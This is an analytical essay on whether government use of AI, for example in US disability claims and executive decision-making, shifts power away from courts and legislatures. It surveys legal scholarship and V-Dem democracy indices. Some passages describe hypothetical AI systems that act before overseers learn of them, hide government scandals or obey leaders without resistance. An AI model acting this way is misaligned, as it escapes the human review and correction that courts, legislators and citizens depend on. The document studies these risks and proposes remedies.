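# Measuring whether AI deployment shifts power between branches of government

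## Branches of government, administrative decisions and automation

Most democracies split public power among three branches. The legislature makes the law, the executive carries it out, and the courts settle disputes about what the law requires. The executive includes the ministries and agencies whose officials decide who receives a pension, a visa or a tax bill. People who think such a decision is unlawful can usually challenge it in court. When an agency automates part of this work, judges and legislators may find it harder to change what the agency does, even if nobody amends a statute or limits a court's powers. Whether this happens and how to detect it are mostly questions for administrative law and political science. They also bear on gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces their participation, without any sudden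 takeover.

In practice, one branch of government may do work that textbooks assign to another. In *The Separation of Powers is a They, Not an It*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2025) divides the separation of powers into six prohibitions, such as those against the legislature exercising executive power and the executive exercising judicial power. But he acknowledges that the US executive exercises a great deal of judicial power, because its agencies decide individual disputes. Agencies also write rules. The statute in the Social Security Administration's *Compilation of the Social Security Laws* gives the head of that agency, which runs US public pensions and disability benefits, "full power and authority to make rules and regulations" as long as they do not contradict the statute. So one agency can write a detailed rule, apply it to a person and hear that person's first appeals before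 anyone outside the executive reviews the case.

### One claim, from application to court

In 1966 Pedro Perales, a 34-year-old truck driver in San Antonio, claimed disability insurance, and the dispute reached the Supreme Court. The Court's opinion quotes the test that Congress had set, an "inability to engage in any substantial gainful activity" because of a medical impairment. Nobody can apply this test mechanically, because two careful examiners could read the same file about a bad back and disagree about whether the claimant can work, and either decision would be lawful. Discretion is this room to choose between outcomes that the law allows.

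Bourns and Sheffner (2017), in *Social Security Litigation in Federal Courts*, describe how a claim like this proceeds. The claimant applies online, by telephone or at a field office. A state agency collects the medical records, and an examiner there, usually working with a medical or psychological consultant, decides whether the person is disabled. If the examiner refuses the claim, the claimant must receive a notice that discusses the evidence and gives the reasons in understandable language. The Social Security Administration traces this duty to statute and applies it to every full or partial refusal since July 1981. Reason-giving, the duty of officials to state their grounds so that others can test them, helps claimants decide what to argue next. For example, a claimant who learns that the examiner discounted a surgeon's letter can respond to that point instead of guessing why the claim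 failed.

In most states, a different team will reconsider the claim on request. After that, the claimant can ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge, who works inside the agency but "had no part in the original decision" (Social Security Administration, *Disagree with Your Disability Decision?*, 2021). Claimants may submit new evidence and question witnesses (Social Security Administration, *Hearing Before an Administrative Law Judge*). The judge then decides afresh (*de novo*) whether the person is disabled, giving the earlier refusal no special weight. Some reformers dislike this arrangement. *Compression and Rationalization*, a paper comparing ways to run mass adjudication, blames it for some of the hearings' inefficiency and questions whether judges should second-guess medical experts.

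A claimant who loses can turn to the Appeals Council, which is still within the agency, and then to a federal district court, where the case leaves the executive branch for the first time. In judicial review, a court examines whether an official act was lawful, not whether it would have granted the benefit itself. Under the standard given in the Department of Justice's *Social Security Act Review Procedures*, the agency's findings of fact are conclusive if "substantial evidence" supports them, meaning evidence that a reasonable mind might accept as adequate. A federal judge who would have believed the claimant's doctor must still uphold a refusal that rests on adequate evidence and a correct reading of the law.

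This makes the hearing inside the agency more important than its place in the sequence suggests. It is the last point at which somebody considers the whole case afresh, and the court later works from the record that the administrative law judge builds there. The judge's independence comes largely from federal personnel law, which, according to the National Academy of Social Insurance's *Phase One Report* (2025), limits how far the agency can review a judge's decision. The academy also reports that for many years some judges granted as few as 10% of claims and others as many as 90%. Discretion probably explains only part of that spread, since judges also make mistakes and may see different mixes of cases. The agency has since narrowed the gap, partly with data analytics. Greater consistency is probably fairer to claimants, but it also leaves individual judges with less discretion than they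 had.

Few claims reach a court. Bourns and Sheffner report about 2.7 million applications, 730,000 requests for a hearing and just over 18,000 court cases in 2015. These figures count activity at each stage in a single year, so they do not follow the same people. The courts sent about 45% of their cases back to the agency, which is roughly 8,000 claims, or 0.3% of a year's applications. Many of those claimants won only a new decision by the same agency. The workload remains similar in size. The Social Security Administration's *70th Anniversary of the Social Security Disability Insurance Program* (2026) reports that more than 2.1 million people sought help from its disability programs in fiscal 2025.

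An official decision is reviewable if the affected person can take it to an independent court or tribunal in practice as well as in law. A claimant who never receives intelligible reasons, or who cannot wait years for a ruling, may be unable to use the legal right to sue. When only a small share of cases reach court, a formal right to sue is therefore not enough to show that decisions are reviewable. The small share does not prove that review is weak either, since many claimants win earlier and some refusals are plainly right.

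### Software that sorts, advises, drafts or decides

Software can enter this process at several points, and its effect on the outcome depends on what officials use it for:

- Sorting software puts cases into an order or a queue. An inventory of AI uses by the Social Security Administration (2024) describes Quick Disability Determinations, a model that screens new applications for those where approval is highly likely and the medical evidence is easy to obtain. Officials then handle those claims faster.
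- Advisory software gives an official information or a recommendation. The National Academy of Social Insurance describes IMAGEN, which organizes medical files that can exceed 1,000 pages and highlights key evidence, and Insight, which checks draft hearing decisions for weaknesses and inconsistencies.
- Drafting software produces text for an official to complete or sign. Since 2006 the agency's hearing offices have used a template tool that generates standard wording, into which staff insert the rationale. Bourns and Sheffner put its share of hearing decisions at 98%. By April 2025 the agency was also exploring generative AI to help write determinations.
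- Deciding software produces the outcome itself. British law has allowed this in social security since 1998. Counsel's *Good decision making*, an article in a magazine for barristers, notes that the Social Security Act of that year permits computers to make decisions but presumes that a human is responsible for operating them.

Agencies tend to describe their own tools as support for staff. In *AI Helps VA Decrease Claims Backlogs*, an official of the US Department of Veterans Affairs told U.S. Medicine that "every disability claim is decided by a trained VA employee". *AI won't replace human claims processors, VA officials say* (Robles, 2026) reports Representative Nikki Budzinski's statement that some of the department's employees report incorrect information from its claims-processing technologies. Both statements could be true, because an employee can make the final decision and still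 rely on a faulty summary of the file, particularly when checking the summary means reading the file.

The British benefits department makes a similar distinction. It told the law reform charity JUSTICE that it automates only rules-based processing steps, which do not replace the decisions themselves. JUSTICE nonetheless concluded in *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* (2021) that automation was causing significant errors in many decisions. The department's distinction may be correct in law, but it is a poor guide to who controls the result. If a program calculates a claimant's income and the award follows from that figure by arithmetic, the program has fixed the award, even if an official signs the letter. This is a "system-settled decision", meaning one in which software fixes the outcome, either with no human involved or with one who almost never departs from the output.

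Lawyers have long used the term "fettering" a discretion for part of this problem, where an official follows a rigid rule although the statute calls for a choice. Counsel's article argues that automated decision-making without enough human oversight may amount to unlawful fettering or to an unlawful delegation of authority. On this view, a claimant could win without showing that the output was wrong, because the complaint would be that nobody with the legal power to choose had done so.

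### Fixed rules and learned models

In a fixed-rule program, people write the conditions in advance. The Appeals Council uses one to analyze hearing decisions. Staff answer a series of questions, and a decision tree maps every path to an outcome that complies with agency policy. A lawyer who obtained the tree could compare it with the statute line by line. A learned model instead takes its patterns from past cases. The Quick Disability Determinations model bases its scores on the application forms of millions of earlier claimants, and the agency routinely refines it, so a year-old description of its behavior may be out of date. Large language models, which learn from huge quantities of text, are also learned models.

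People use the word "AI" for all of these. In *Super intelligence at Social Security*, the Social Security Administration calls its tools "super intelligence" and says it has used them for more than 20 years, since well before the current language models. How a tool works matters more than what it is called, because much of the documented evidence about automated government comes from fixed-rule programs, some of them very simple.

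That evidence probably carries over well to learned models for some purposes. Whether refused claimants appeal, whether officials depart from the software's output and whether an agency obeys a ruling depend more on deadlines, staffing and law than on how the software works. The evidence is a weaker guide to errors in decisions and the reasons given for them. A fixed-rule program with an unlawful rule repeats the same mistake in every matching case, so a court that finds the rule can order the agency to remove it. A learned model may treat similar people differently without anyone having written down why, and a language model can draft a fluent explanation that has little to do with how the decision was made.

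### What counts as a shift between branches

*On Democratic Backsliding* (Bermeo, 2016) defines executive aggrandizement as the process in which elected executives "weaken checks on executive power one by one" through institutional changes that make it harder for the opposition to challenge them. Unlike a coup, the process is slow and leaves the same executive in office. For Bermeo, the defining feature is that each change goes to a vote or is legally decreed by a freely elected official, so the executive can present it as a democratic mandate. Turkey is one of the main examples. A 2010 referendum there gave the president the power to name fourteen of the seventeen Constitutional Court judges. A 2014 law extended the justice minister's control over the judiciary, and within six months more than three thousand sitting judges had lost their posts.

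Automation fits this definition only loosely. An agency that buys software to clear a backlog may not intend to weaken the courts, and the change that matters could be a threshold in a settings file that nobody voted on. An elected executive could also adopt software to avoid review, which would be aggrandizement by new means. But a measure that looked only for hostile laws or hostile intent would miss accidental shifts in power.

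An interbranch shift is a lasting change in which branch can settle an outcome against the wishes of another. If an agency wants to refuse a claim and a court considers the refusal unlawful, for example, the question is which of them gets its way. A bad year or a temporary backlog does not count as a lasting change. The outcome also needs to be specified, because a court can settle one person's case without settling the rule behind it. Bourns and Sheffner report that the Social Security Administration generally applies a single national standard, and only occasionally issues a ruling that accepts a conflicting appeals court decision as binding within that court's region. A claimant who wins in court may therefore get the benefit while the agency treats the next claimant as before. Software could widen this gap if an agency corrected individual awards without changing the software itself.

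Executive activity can increase without shifting power between branches. Suppose that software lets an agency decide twice as many claims a year, while claimants still receive proper reasons, appeal as often as before and win when they should, and the agency still obeys the rulings. The courts can then settle everything they could before. An active executive can also lose often in court. Brookings' *Democratic erosion* (2023) says that the first Trump administration lost nearly 80% of the time on matters of administrative law, in large part because it disregarded basic procedure, and adds that not every expansion of presidential authority is a problem.

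A reasonable objection is that courts have limited capacity. Disability cases already made up about 7% of the civil dockets of the federal district courts in 2015. If refusals doubled but the number of judges did not, waiting times might grow until a victory came too late to help. That would be a real shift in power if it lasted. The evidence for it would be the delays and lost remedies, because the number of agency decisions would be the same even if the courts had kept up.

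A shift in power between branches differs from a rise in state capacity, which is a state's ability to carry out its policies. The Social Security Administration says that initial disability decisions now arrive 40 days faster than in January 2025, and that waits for hearings have reached historic lows. Whatever the cause, faster decisions make the state more capable without making it less accountable, and quicker hearings probably strengthen review because claimants reach an independent judge sooner. An interbranch shift also differs from a change in the government's power over AI companies. Licensing a developer or restricting its exports changes the relation between the state and a private firm, but it isn't evidence of whether a court could overrule the ministry that issued the order.

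Where to look for a shift in power depends partly on a country's constitution. In a presidential system such as that of the United States, voters elect the president and the legislature separately, so the two can openly fight over a budget or a refusal to hand over documents. In a parliamentary system, the government holds office because a majority in parliament supports it. It therefore rarely loses votes even in healthy times, and an unbroken run of victories is weak evidence of a shift. Ministers who want legal authority for automated decisions can often get it from their own majority, so checks on them depend more on courts, tribunals, opposition members and committees. Turkey had a parliamentary system when Recep Tayyip Erdoğan became prime minister, and the governing party used its strength in parliament to pass more than five hundred laws in the first two years. Presidents can also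 gain control of the legislature. *The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding* (Haggard and Kaufman, 2021), an essay on sixteen cases that include the United States, treats such control by rulers as one of three mechanisms of backsliding.

Anyone who claims that AI "strengthens the executive" should therefore specify which other branch it is strengthened against. *Separation of Powers Metatheory*, a review in the *Columbia Law Review*, describes the separation of powers as a set of relations between pairs of branches, complicated by the fact that two branches sometimes side against the third. It argues that writers often fail to specify which relation they mean. The balance of power can shift in opposite directions in different pairs. According to the Brookings commentary, the US Congress had become poorly placed to check the president by 2023, while the courts had gained power.

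## Why AI might strengthen the executive, and why it might not

The most detailed argument that AI will move power toward the executive comes from American legal scholars writing about the presidency. Rozenshtein's lecture *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025) describes five mechanisms through which AI could concentrate power in the White House. Four of them (emergency powers, full enforcement of the law, mass messaging, and secrecy around opaque systems) expand what a president can do. The fifth, central control of officials, affects how faithfully the executive does what the president wants. These two effects need separate measures because a president could gain control of every agency while courts overrule those agencies as often as before, and an agency could escape review without the president knowing what it had done.

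Rozenshtein thinks that existing tools, or ones a few years away, are enough for all five mechanisms, and that these fit comfortably within current constitutional doctrine. The argument therefore depends mainly on how governments behave once they have the tools, and doesn't require superintelligence.

### Four ways to widen power

Presidents can act alone in an emergency, partly on inherent constitutional authority and partly under statutes, and US courts usually defer to them. In Rozenshtein's account, the practical limit was that wars and crises ended. AI could remove that limit by giving hostile states a way to keep attacking power grids and banks, so that the threat never fully recedes. In the lecture's example, a cyberattack passes within 48 hours, but the surveillance that the government set up in response stays. However, the presidency already operates under more than 40 continuing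 national emergencies, according to the lecture. Emergencies were common well before AI had much to do with them, so a simple count of declarations would mostly measure something other than AI's effect.

No agency can pursue every violation, so officials choose which ones to pursue. The Supreme Court has presumed that courts cannot review decisions not to enforce, because agencies must ration scarce resources. Software that identified every overstayed visa and generated an order for each one would end that scarcity. Rozenshtein argues that this would make the law harsher than Congress intended, since legislators set severe penalties on the assumption that prosecutors would overlook minor cases. A president could reply that Congress wrote the rule and can rewrite it. Enforcing a law against everyone also reduces the executive's discretion. The executive gains most if it can choose which laws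 or people are subject to full enforcement, so selective use of full enforcement is a better warning sign than the volume of enforcement.

The First Amendment would not stop an administration from using AI for mass messaging, because it does not restrict the government's own speech. Until now, staff and money have limited the amount of that speech. Rozenshtein imagines a scandal in 2027 in which an administration sends each voter a different account of the same congressional investigation, until the public cannot agree on basic facts. This is the most indirect of the mechanisms. A court order binds an agency whether or not voters have heard of it, so if mass messaging weakens the other branches, it probably does so by making it less politically damaging to ignore them. Opposition parties, journalists and members of Congress can also use similar tools.

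The remaining way AI could widen executive power is the "double black box", legal scholar Ashley Deeks's term for an AI system that nobody can fully explain, inside a national security apparatus that outsiders are not allowed to inspect. Speed makes oversight even harder. In one of Rozenshtein's scenarios, a foreign system probes the US electrical grid at 3:47 in the morning. Within about a second, a military AI chooses to counterattack under authority that officials delegated in advance, and three minutes after the probe it has disrupted the other country's networks. An officer learns of the operation at 3:51, the president hears about it at breakfast, and congressional leaders find out when the news breaks later that day. Congress loses influence in this scenario, but so does the president, who played no part in the decision. This mechanism could therefore weaken the president's personal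 control even as it frees the executive branch from outside checks.

### One way to tighten control

Harry Truman predicted that Eisenhower, a career general, would give orders from the Oval Office and find that "nothing will happen." One person cannot supervise nearly three million employees. The unitary executive theory holds that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to direct and dismiss the officials who use it. That theory has gained legal support. Caputo (2026) reports in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* that in June 2026 the Supreme Court overruled the 1935 precedent that had let Congress protect the heads of expert agencies from removal. But being able to fire an agency head does not let a president see what examiners in field offices decide each day.

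Rozenshtein thinks AI could close this practical gap. The White House could train a model on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts, and agencies could run every memo through it. Staff would periodically show the president a sample of the model's answers and correct any drift. Agencies would then have a predicted presidential position even on subjects the president had never thought about, such as wetlands permits or organic labeling.

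There is little evidence that anyone has built such a system. The lecture's real example is DOGE, the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency. According to the lecture, DOGE used Meta's Llama 2 model to classify federal employees' replies to a mass email. When Goldsmith questioned him a few weeks later in *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Rozenshtein said that the claim came from press reports and that he did not know how far the effort got.

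In the same conversation, Rozenshtein narrowed the claim to one that is easier to defend, which is that AI need only reflect the president's wishes better than today's officials do. He thinks even a 10% more powerful executive would matter a great deal. He also pointed to routine decisions about individuals, which he said make up perhaps 99% of what the executive does by volume. For example, an agency could score every asylum application with one model, and successive presidents could change the threshold for approval. That threshold would be the operative rule, meaning the one that determines outcomes in practice, and changing it might require neither a statute nor the cooperation of the officers who handle the cases. Disability claims are similar. Central control seems most feasible for these routine decisions, and agencies also keep the most data on them.

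### The argument from unity and workload

O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026), in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, expanded the argument into a research agenda. They hypothesize that further progress in AI will probably empower the executive at the expense of Congress and the courts unless policy counteracts it. They consider AI, as currently developed, a centralizing technology because a government can control data centers and model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) more easily than it can control millions of skilled people. The branch that acts with the most unity should therefore benefit most, and Congress has hundreds of members who disagree with each other and often put their party before the institution. The executive also has more tasks, and so more places to use AI.

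The agenda draws four structural risks from this:

- *Less resistance to unlawful or unpopular orders.* Officials sometimes refuse because they have moral commitments, and because a later administration could prosecute them. AI systems would by default have neither reason, and their makers would probably optimize them for obedience.
- *Less exposure of scandals.* Employees revealed the abuses at Abu Ghraib and many others. The government would build its AI systems to keep secrets, and might then give them its most controversial work.
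- *Action too quick for review.* A court cannot block something that has already happened. The people harmed would have to seek a remedy afterward, which is harder to win against the federal government and may be inadequate.
- *Obscured attribution.* An AI agent acting online need not reveal that it works for the government, so its victim may not know whom to sue.

Speed and attribution directly affect courts. Resistance and exposure concern civil servants, who check the executive from inside and give Congress much of its information.

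O'Keefe and colleagues concede that state-of-the-art AI has "yet to fundamentally transform the functioning of the executive branch", and expect government adoption to keep lagging behind the private sector. The available counts are consistent with this. Caputo cites a federal inventory, updated in April 2026, of 3,611 AI uses, 445 of them high-impact. About half of the total, 1,818, were deployed or in pilot, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable*. The inventory is a poor measure of power, because it would count a mail sorter and a system that settles benefit claims as one entry each.

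*Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* lists recent strains on checks on the US executive, most of which AI did not cause, such as the mass firing of inspectors general (the watchdogs inside agencies) and the growing difficulty of securing preliminary injunctions. If courts lose power while agencies are adopting AI, these strains could explain much or all of the loss.

### Testing the premises

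The case that AI will shift power toward the executive needs most of the following to be true:

- The executive adopts AI earlier, and for more tasks, than courts and legislatures do.
- The executive acts as one body when it uses AI.
- AI systems follow leaders' instructions more faithfully than officials do.
- Courts and legislatures cannot understand what the executive does with AI, or cannot respond in time.

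Some of the few figures on uneven adoption across branches come from the Netherlands. In *Digitalisering en de (dis)balans binnen de trias politica*, Passchier (2020) argues that the executive has benefited most from digitalization. Dutch tax and benefit agencies have used algorithms to make millions of decisions a year since at least the 1990s. A 2019 count found 74 uses of AI in the public sector. In a 2018 survey, 27 of 32 responding public bodies that ran fixed-rule algorithms said they also used ones that learn from past cases. The courts' digital projects had gone badly, however, and Passchier knew of no systematic use of AI in parliament.

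These figures are old and cover one country, and the claim about parliament is one scholar's impression. The point about workload better supports the claim that adoption is uneven, since executives have far more tasks to automate. The gap's effect on power is less clear, because a court can examine one system without thousands of tools, as long as it has access to that system and somebody who understands it.

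The premise that the executive is unified is weaker. Bernstein and Rodríguez (2023), in *The Diffuse Executive*, call the unitary executive "an exacting ideal" because it assumes a strict hierarchy in which every level carries out the decisions of the level above. AI might bring the executive closer to that ideal, or it might shift power to someone else. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) compares modern leaders to Ming emperors who approved documents that others had drafted. A leader can still refuse a draft, but signing is easier because anyone who wrongly overrides the software takes the full blame. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026), which concerns organizations in general, argues that control moves to whoever designs and configures the AI agents. In a government, that could be a vendor or a mid-level technical team.

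An executive too divided to control its officials centrally may still escape review by the courts. Passchier describes Dutch agencies that base decisions on data recorded by other agencies or private firms, which leaves it unclear who must answer for a mistake. A judge may find such a network harder to check than a single ministry.

On obedience, Goldsmith doubted that a model could learn a president's preferences when those preferences are unstable, and asked what would happen to the new facts and arguments that officials raise when they deliberate. He was also skeptical that the US government could build such a system within three to five years. Rozenshtein accepted much of this for prominent decisions and government-wide systems, but not for narrow, repetitive tasks such as asylum scoring, which seems right. Obedience could also serve the other branches, depending on who writes the specification.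 O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether designers could make executive AI comply automatically with court orders or send live updates to congressional committees.

The evidence is mixed on the last premise, that overseers cannot keep up. Passchier gives three reasons why judges and legislators struggle to understand government systems: agencies and vendors keep details secret, overseers lack expertise, and some models are too complex for anyone to understand. But Dutch courts have checked the government's use of such systems without any AI of their own. In 2017 the Council of State required officials who relied on a program for calculating nitrogen emissions to publish, in full and without being asked, the choices, data and assumptions behind it. The Supreme Court later adopted the same test. In 2020 a court in The Hague found that SyRI, a system that pooled agencies' data to flag possible fraud,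 breached the European Convention on Human Rights. Disclosure orders work well against secrecy, but they help less with missing expertise and hardly at all with models that experts cannot explain.

Passchier recommends that courts and parliaments use more technology themselves, hire more technical support, and demand systems that people can explain and audit. He adds that well-designed algorithms might even improve the balance by recording what they do and reporting it to parliament automatically.

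### AI as an aid to oversight

Caputo develops that possibility into a general theory. Modern problems require expert agencies, but outsiders struggle to understand those agencies' decisions. In response, since 1887, when Congress created a commission to regulate railroads, US law has increasingly required agencies to keep records, give reasons and disclose information. Changing one number in an air-quality standard recently took three years, 700,000 public comments and a 200-page explanation. Caputo argues that AI could make such material easier to understand. For instance, congressional staff could ask an AI which assumptions drive a cost estimate and see how the estimate changes under different ones.

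Automation could also widen the effect of a court ruling against an agency. When a judge corrects one of thousands of human examiners, the others may not change what they do, whereas a court-ordered change to a shared system affects every case the system handles. This benefit depends on courts being able to order changes to the software and confirm that the agency made them. Otherwise, the agency could fix individual awards and leave the software unchanged.

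Caputo proposes three legal devices to make this work:

- A *Model and System Dossier* would join the official record whenever an agency relies on a new AI system in making rules or deciding cases. It would document the system's purpose, data, tested performance, changes and responsible officials. It would also cover whether human reviewers really use their discretion.
- A *material-model-change trigger* would require new process when an update significantly alters outcomes, the factors behind them, or the groups they affect. The agency would have to update the dossier, give notice and explain the expected impact. Minor updates would go ahead freely.
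- *Deference to audit* would change what courts defer to. If an agency had put its system through a defined audit with independent verification, judges would presume that the technical parts of its decision were reasonable. Challengers could still win by identifying specific flaws.

The trigger is the most useful of these for detecting an interbranch shift, because it would expose changes to operative rules that nobody voted on. Deference to audit is riskier, because it would give the executive a new way to win in court if the executive controlled the audits. Judges would have to trust auditors, some of whom would work inside the agency or the White House budget office. Caputo recognizes that internal auditors may lack independence and would add inspectors general and the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress. But after the recent firings of inspectors general, their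 independence is hard to take for granted.

Caputo also says the proposal works only if the cost of oversight grows more slowly than the complexity of the systems. It would be proved wrong if audit costs rose in proportion to that complexity, because the dossier would then just add another layer of paperwork. Cheaper oversight also cannot make legislators want to oversee a president of their own party.

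The two sides disagree less than they seem to. O'Keefe and colleagues predict what will happen without intervention, and Caputo describes possible interventions. Because his devices are still proposals, the pessimistic forecast is probably the better guide to the near future in the United States, at least for routine decisions that few people challenge.

### Predictions that evidence could contradict

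The table states each mechanism as a falsifiable claim and adds three claims from the wider debate: that the executive adopts AI first, that it acts faster than courts can, and that AI reduces the resources needed for oversight. A null result counts against a mechanism only where an agency has deployed AI for the task.

Greater consistency in decisions, such as among Social Security judges, is weak evidence of central control on its own, because it need not reflect a president's wishes. A sudden change in outcomes after a new political instruction, with no change in the law or the mix of cases, would be stronger evidence. So would a fall in the override rate, the share of a system's recommendations that the responsible official changes.

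| Mechanism | Prediction | Measurable sign | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency powers | AI-enabled threats lead to more emergencies that last longer | Number and length of declarations citing such threats; powers still in use after the attack ends | These emergencies expire, or Congress and courts end them, as readily as others |
| Full enforcement | Agencies pursue far more minor violations, in areas the executive selects | Enforcement actions per known violation, by offense and group, before and after automation | Detection improves but enforcement rates and targets stay the same |
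| Mass messaging | Defying a court or legislature costs the executive less support | Volume of government messages during a dispute; public knowledge of the dispute; later compliance | Messaging grows while public knowledge and compliance hold steady |
| Secrecy around opaque systems | Overseers receive less usable information, and receive it later | Share of requests for system records that agencies refuse; delay before committees learn of an operation | Overseers get equally prompt and complete answers about operations with and without AI |
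| Central control of officials | Routine outcomes follow leaders' preferences without a change in law | Sudden shifts in approval rates after a new instruction or threshold; falling override rates | Outcomes move no faster than they did after ordinary written guidance |
| Earlier adoption by the executive | The gap in technical capacity between branches widens and weakens review | AI tools and technical staff in each branch; success of challenges to automated decisions | The gap widens but challengers win as often in comparable cases |
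| Action faster than review | More government actions finish before a judge can intervene | Share of challenged actions already complete at the first hearing | Courts halt automated actions as early and as often as manual ones |
| Cheaper oversight | AI helps courts and legislatures find and correct more errors | Audit cost per system; errors found; share of affected cases corrected after a ruling | Audit costs rise in step with complexity, or agencies correct only the cases that reach court |

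## Existing measures of the balance between branches

Political scientists were measuring the balance between branches long before agencies used much AI. Their measures work reasonably well for open conflict, such as a president defying a supreme court or dismissing the officials who audit ministries. But almost all of them treat a whole country or statute as one unit, so they work much less well when an agency changes a threshold in its software while every law and institution stays the same.

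### From expert answers to an index

Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project based at the University of Gothenburg, produces the largest global dataset on democracy. It includes an index of judicial constraints on the executive and an index of legislative constraints, each running from 0 (weakest) to 1. The V-Dem Institute's *Structure of V-Dem Indices, Components, and Indicators* (2026) lists the indicators behind them:

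- Judicial constraints combine five indicators: whether the executive respects the constitution, whether it complies with the high court, whether it complies with other courts, and how independent the high court and the lower courts are.
- Legislative constraints combine four: whether the legislature questions officials, whether it investigates the executive in practice, what opposition parties in the legislature can do, and how well other bodies oversee the executive.

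The raw data are expert opinions. According to the V-Dem Steering Committee's *Release statement for version 16 of the V-Dem dataset*, typically five or more experts rate each indicator independently. *Methodology* (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 85% of the experts are academics and about two-thirds are nationals or residents of the country they rate. For most indicators, the experts pick a score from 0 to 4, using a written description of each score, and state how confident they are.

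Experts apply different standards, so one may answer "somewhat" where another answers "not really". V-Dem's statistical model therefore treats each rating as an imperfect measure of an underlying condition, and estimates where each expert places the boundaries between points on the scale. Suppose two experts both think that a legislature has become slightly less willing to investigate ministers. The stricter one moves from 3 to 2, while the other stays at 3 because the change didn't cross that expert's boundary. The model can treat these answers as consistent. It also estimates how reliable each expert is and gives less weight to the less reliable ones.

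Most experts rate only one country, so it is hard to tell whether a low rating reflects bad government or strict experts. To help separate the two, about 600 "bridge coders", roughly 12% of the experts, rate more than one country. Experts can also rate short descriptions of invented cases. Everyone has the same facts about these cases, so differences in the ratings mostly reflect differences in standards.

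Factor analysis then extracts what the indicators in each group have in common, giving more weight to indicators that move closely with the others. For example, the indicator for the legislature's investigations shares about 73% of its variance with the common factor, while the one for its questioning of officials shares only about 48%. V-Dem repeats this step 600 times with different plausible values for each indicator, so the final range of uncertainty reflects the experts' disagreement. It then uses the normal distribution to convert the result to a scale from 0 to 1. A score of 0.61 therefore places a country relative to the other countries and years in the dataset, and doesn't mean that its legislature wins 61% of its disputes with the executive.

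### The US scores for 2025

*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) found that the US index of legislative constraints fell from 0.86 in 2024 to 0.61 in 2025. The report calls this a loss of one-third, although 29% is closer. The drop is by far the largest in a single year in US history and leaves the index at its lowest level in over 100 years. Judicial constraints fell from 0.90 to 0.84, their lowest level since 1900.

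The published scores somewhat exaggerate how much more legislative constraints fell than judicial ones. The conversion to a scale from 0 to 1 squeezes together scores near the top, so a small drop from 0.90 represents more change than the same drop from 0.70. Reversing the conversion gives a fall of about 0.8 standard units for legislative constraints and 0.3 for judicial ones, a ratio of a bit under three, compared with four in the published scores.

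The "legislative constraints" index also includes an indicator of executive oversight by bodies other than the legislature, such as a comptroller general or an ombudsman. Nord and colleagues report that this indicator had the steepest fall within the index, from 3.2 in 2023 to 1.4 in 2025 on a scale from 0 to 4. They present this as a decline in congressional oversight, but it probably reflects events like the firing of inspectors general at 17 or more agencies. The separate indicator for investigations by the legislature also fell, from 3.7 to 2.3, so the experts did see Congress as a weaker check. The index's overall fall therefore partly reflects the loss of watchdogs inside the executive, not only a shift of power from Congress to the president.

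The experts recorded substantial declines in the government's compliance with the high court and other courts, and in the high court's independence. The independence of lower courts did not decline significantly, which is consistent with district judges repeatedly ruling against the administration that year. A court can remain independent while the government becomes less willing to obey it, and the combined index partly hides this difference.

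V-Dem's headline figure hides more. The Liberal Democracy Index combines an electoral score, E, with a liberal score, L, which is the average of judicial constraints, legislative constraints, and equality before the law. The formula is:

Liberal democracy = 0.25 × E^1.585 + 0.25 × L + 0.5 × E^1.585 × L

For the United States in 2025, E was 0.74 and L was about 0.76 (the average of 0.84, 0.61 and 0.82). The formula gives 0.58, close to the published 0.57. If legislative constraints had stayed at 0.86 instead of falling to 0.61, the result would have been about 0.63. The largest recorded fall in a US check on the executive therefore lowered the headline index by only about 0.05, in a year when the index fell by 0.18. The separate indices are much better evidence of a shift in power between branches.

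All of these scores are uncertain. The V-Dem Steering Committee gives a 68% credible interval of 0.51 to 0.62 for the US headline figure, meaning that under the model there is a 68% probability that the true value is in that range. Even the top of the range is well below the 2024 estimate of 0.75. The Pew Research Center compared V-Dem with two other ratings of American democracy and found that all three showed notable declines in 2025. That agreement makes it less likely that V-Dem's result is due to its particular panel or model, though raters at different organizations may well read the same news.

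The scores describe the situation on December 31, 2025, so they miss later events, one of which shows how hard compliance can be to rate. When the Supreme Court restricted President Trump's tariffs in early 2026, he imposed a new 10% global tariff under a different legal provision. Nord and colleagues consider this a circumvention of the court, but a defender could reply that the president obeyed the ruling and used another power that Congress had granted. Experts might give a high rating if they ask whether the government complied, but a low one if they ask whether the court changed the outcome. The second question matters more for measuring a shift in power between branches.

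V-Dem recalculates its entire dataset every year as it recruits experts and improves its methods, so a comparison over time should take all its scores from the same version.

### Presidents who control the other branches

A different approach is to measure a president's ability to control the legislature and the courts. Global Americans' *Presidential hegemony and democratic deterioration* summarizes a study of this kind by the political scientists Aníbal Pérez-Liñán, Nicolás Schmidt and Daniela Vairo, who call this ability "hegemony." They built two indices of it and followed democratic governments in 18 Latin American countries from 1925 to 2016 to see how long democracy lasted.

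Democracies with more hegemonic presidents were more likely to break down. This finding challenged an older worry about presidential systems, that a president and a hostile congress would reach a deadlock only a coup could end. In these countries, a president whom nobody could block was the greater danger. Such presidents used the state to weaken the opposition, and the weaker opposition let them extend their control to more institutions.

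Causation could also run the other way, because a democracy that is already failing may be easy for a president to dominate. To address this, the study used each country's record of effective legislatures between 1825 and 1924, which may help predict how far later presidents dominated but cannot have been caused by a recent crisis. The link between hegemony and breakdown remained. The test is imperfect because a long legislative tradition could also protect democracy in other ways, for instance by shaping what voters will tolerate. The study also found hints that strong formal powers may help a president govern, which makes breakdown less likely, while also making hegemony easier to achieve.

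These findings are a good reason to care about the balance between branches, but the indices would be of little use for studying automation. A president could face an opposition congress and an independent court, and so rate low on hegemony, even if neither could find out how the benefits agency's software refuses claims.

### Attempts to gain power and their results

Studies that start from a fall in democracy scores tend to miss executives who tried to escape checks on their power and failed. Laebens (2023), in *Beyond Democratic Backsliding*, therefore looks for the attempts directly. She counts an elected leader as aggrandizing if the leader weakens both horizontal accountability (to courts, legislatures and other state bodies) and vertical accountability (to voters and the opposition) at about the same time.

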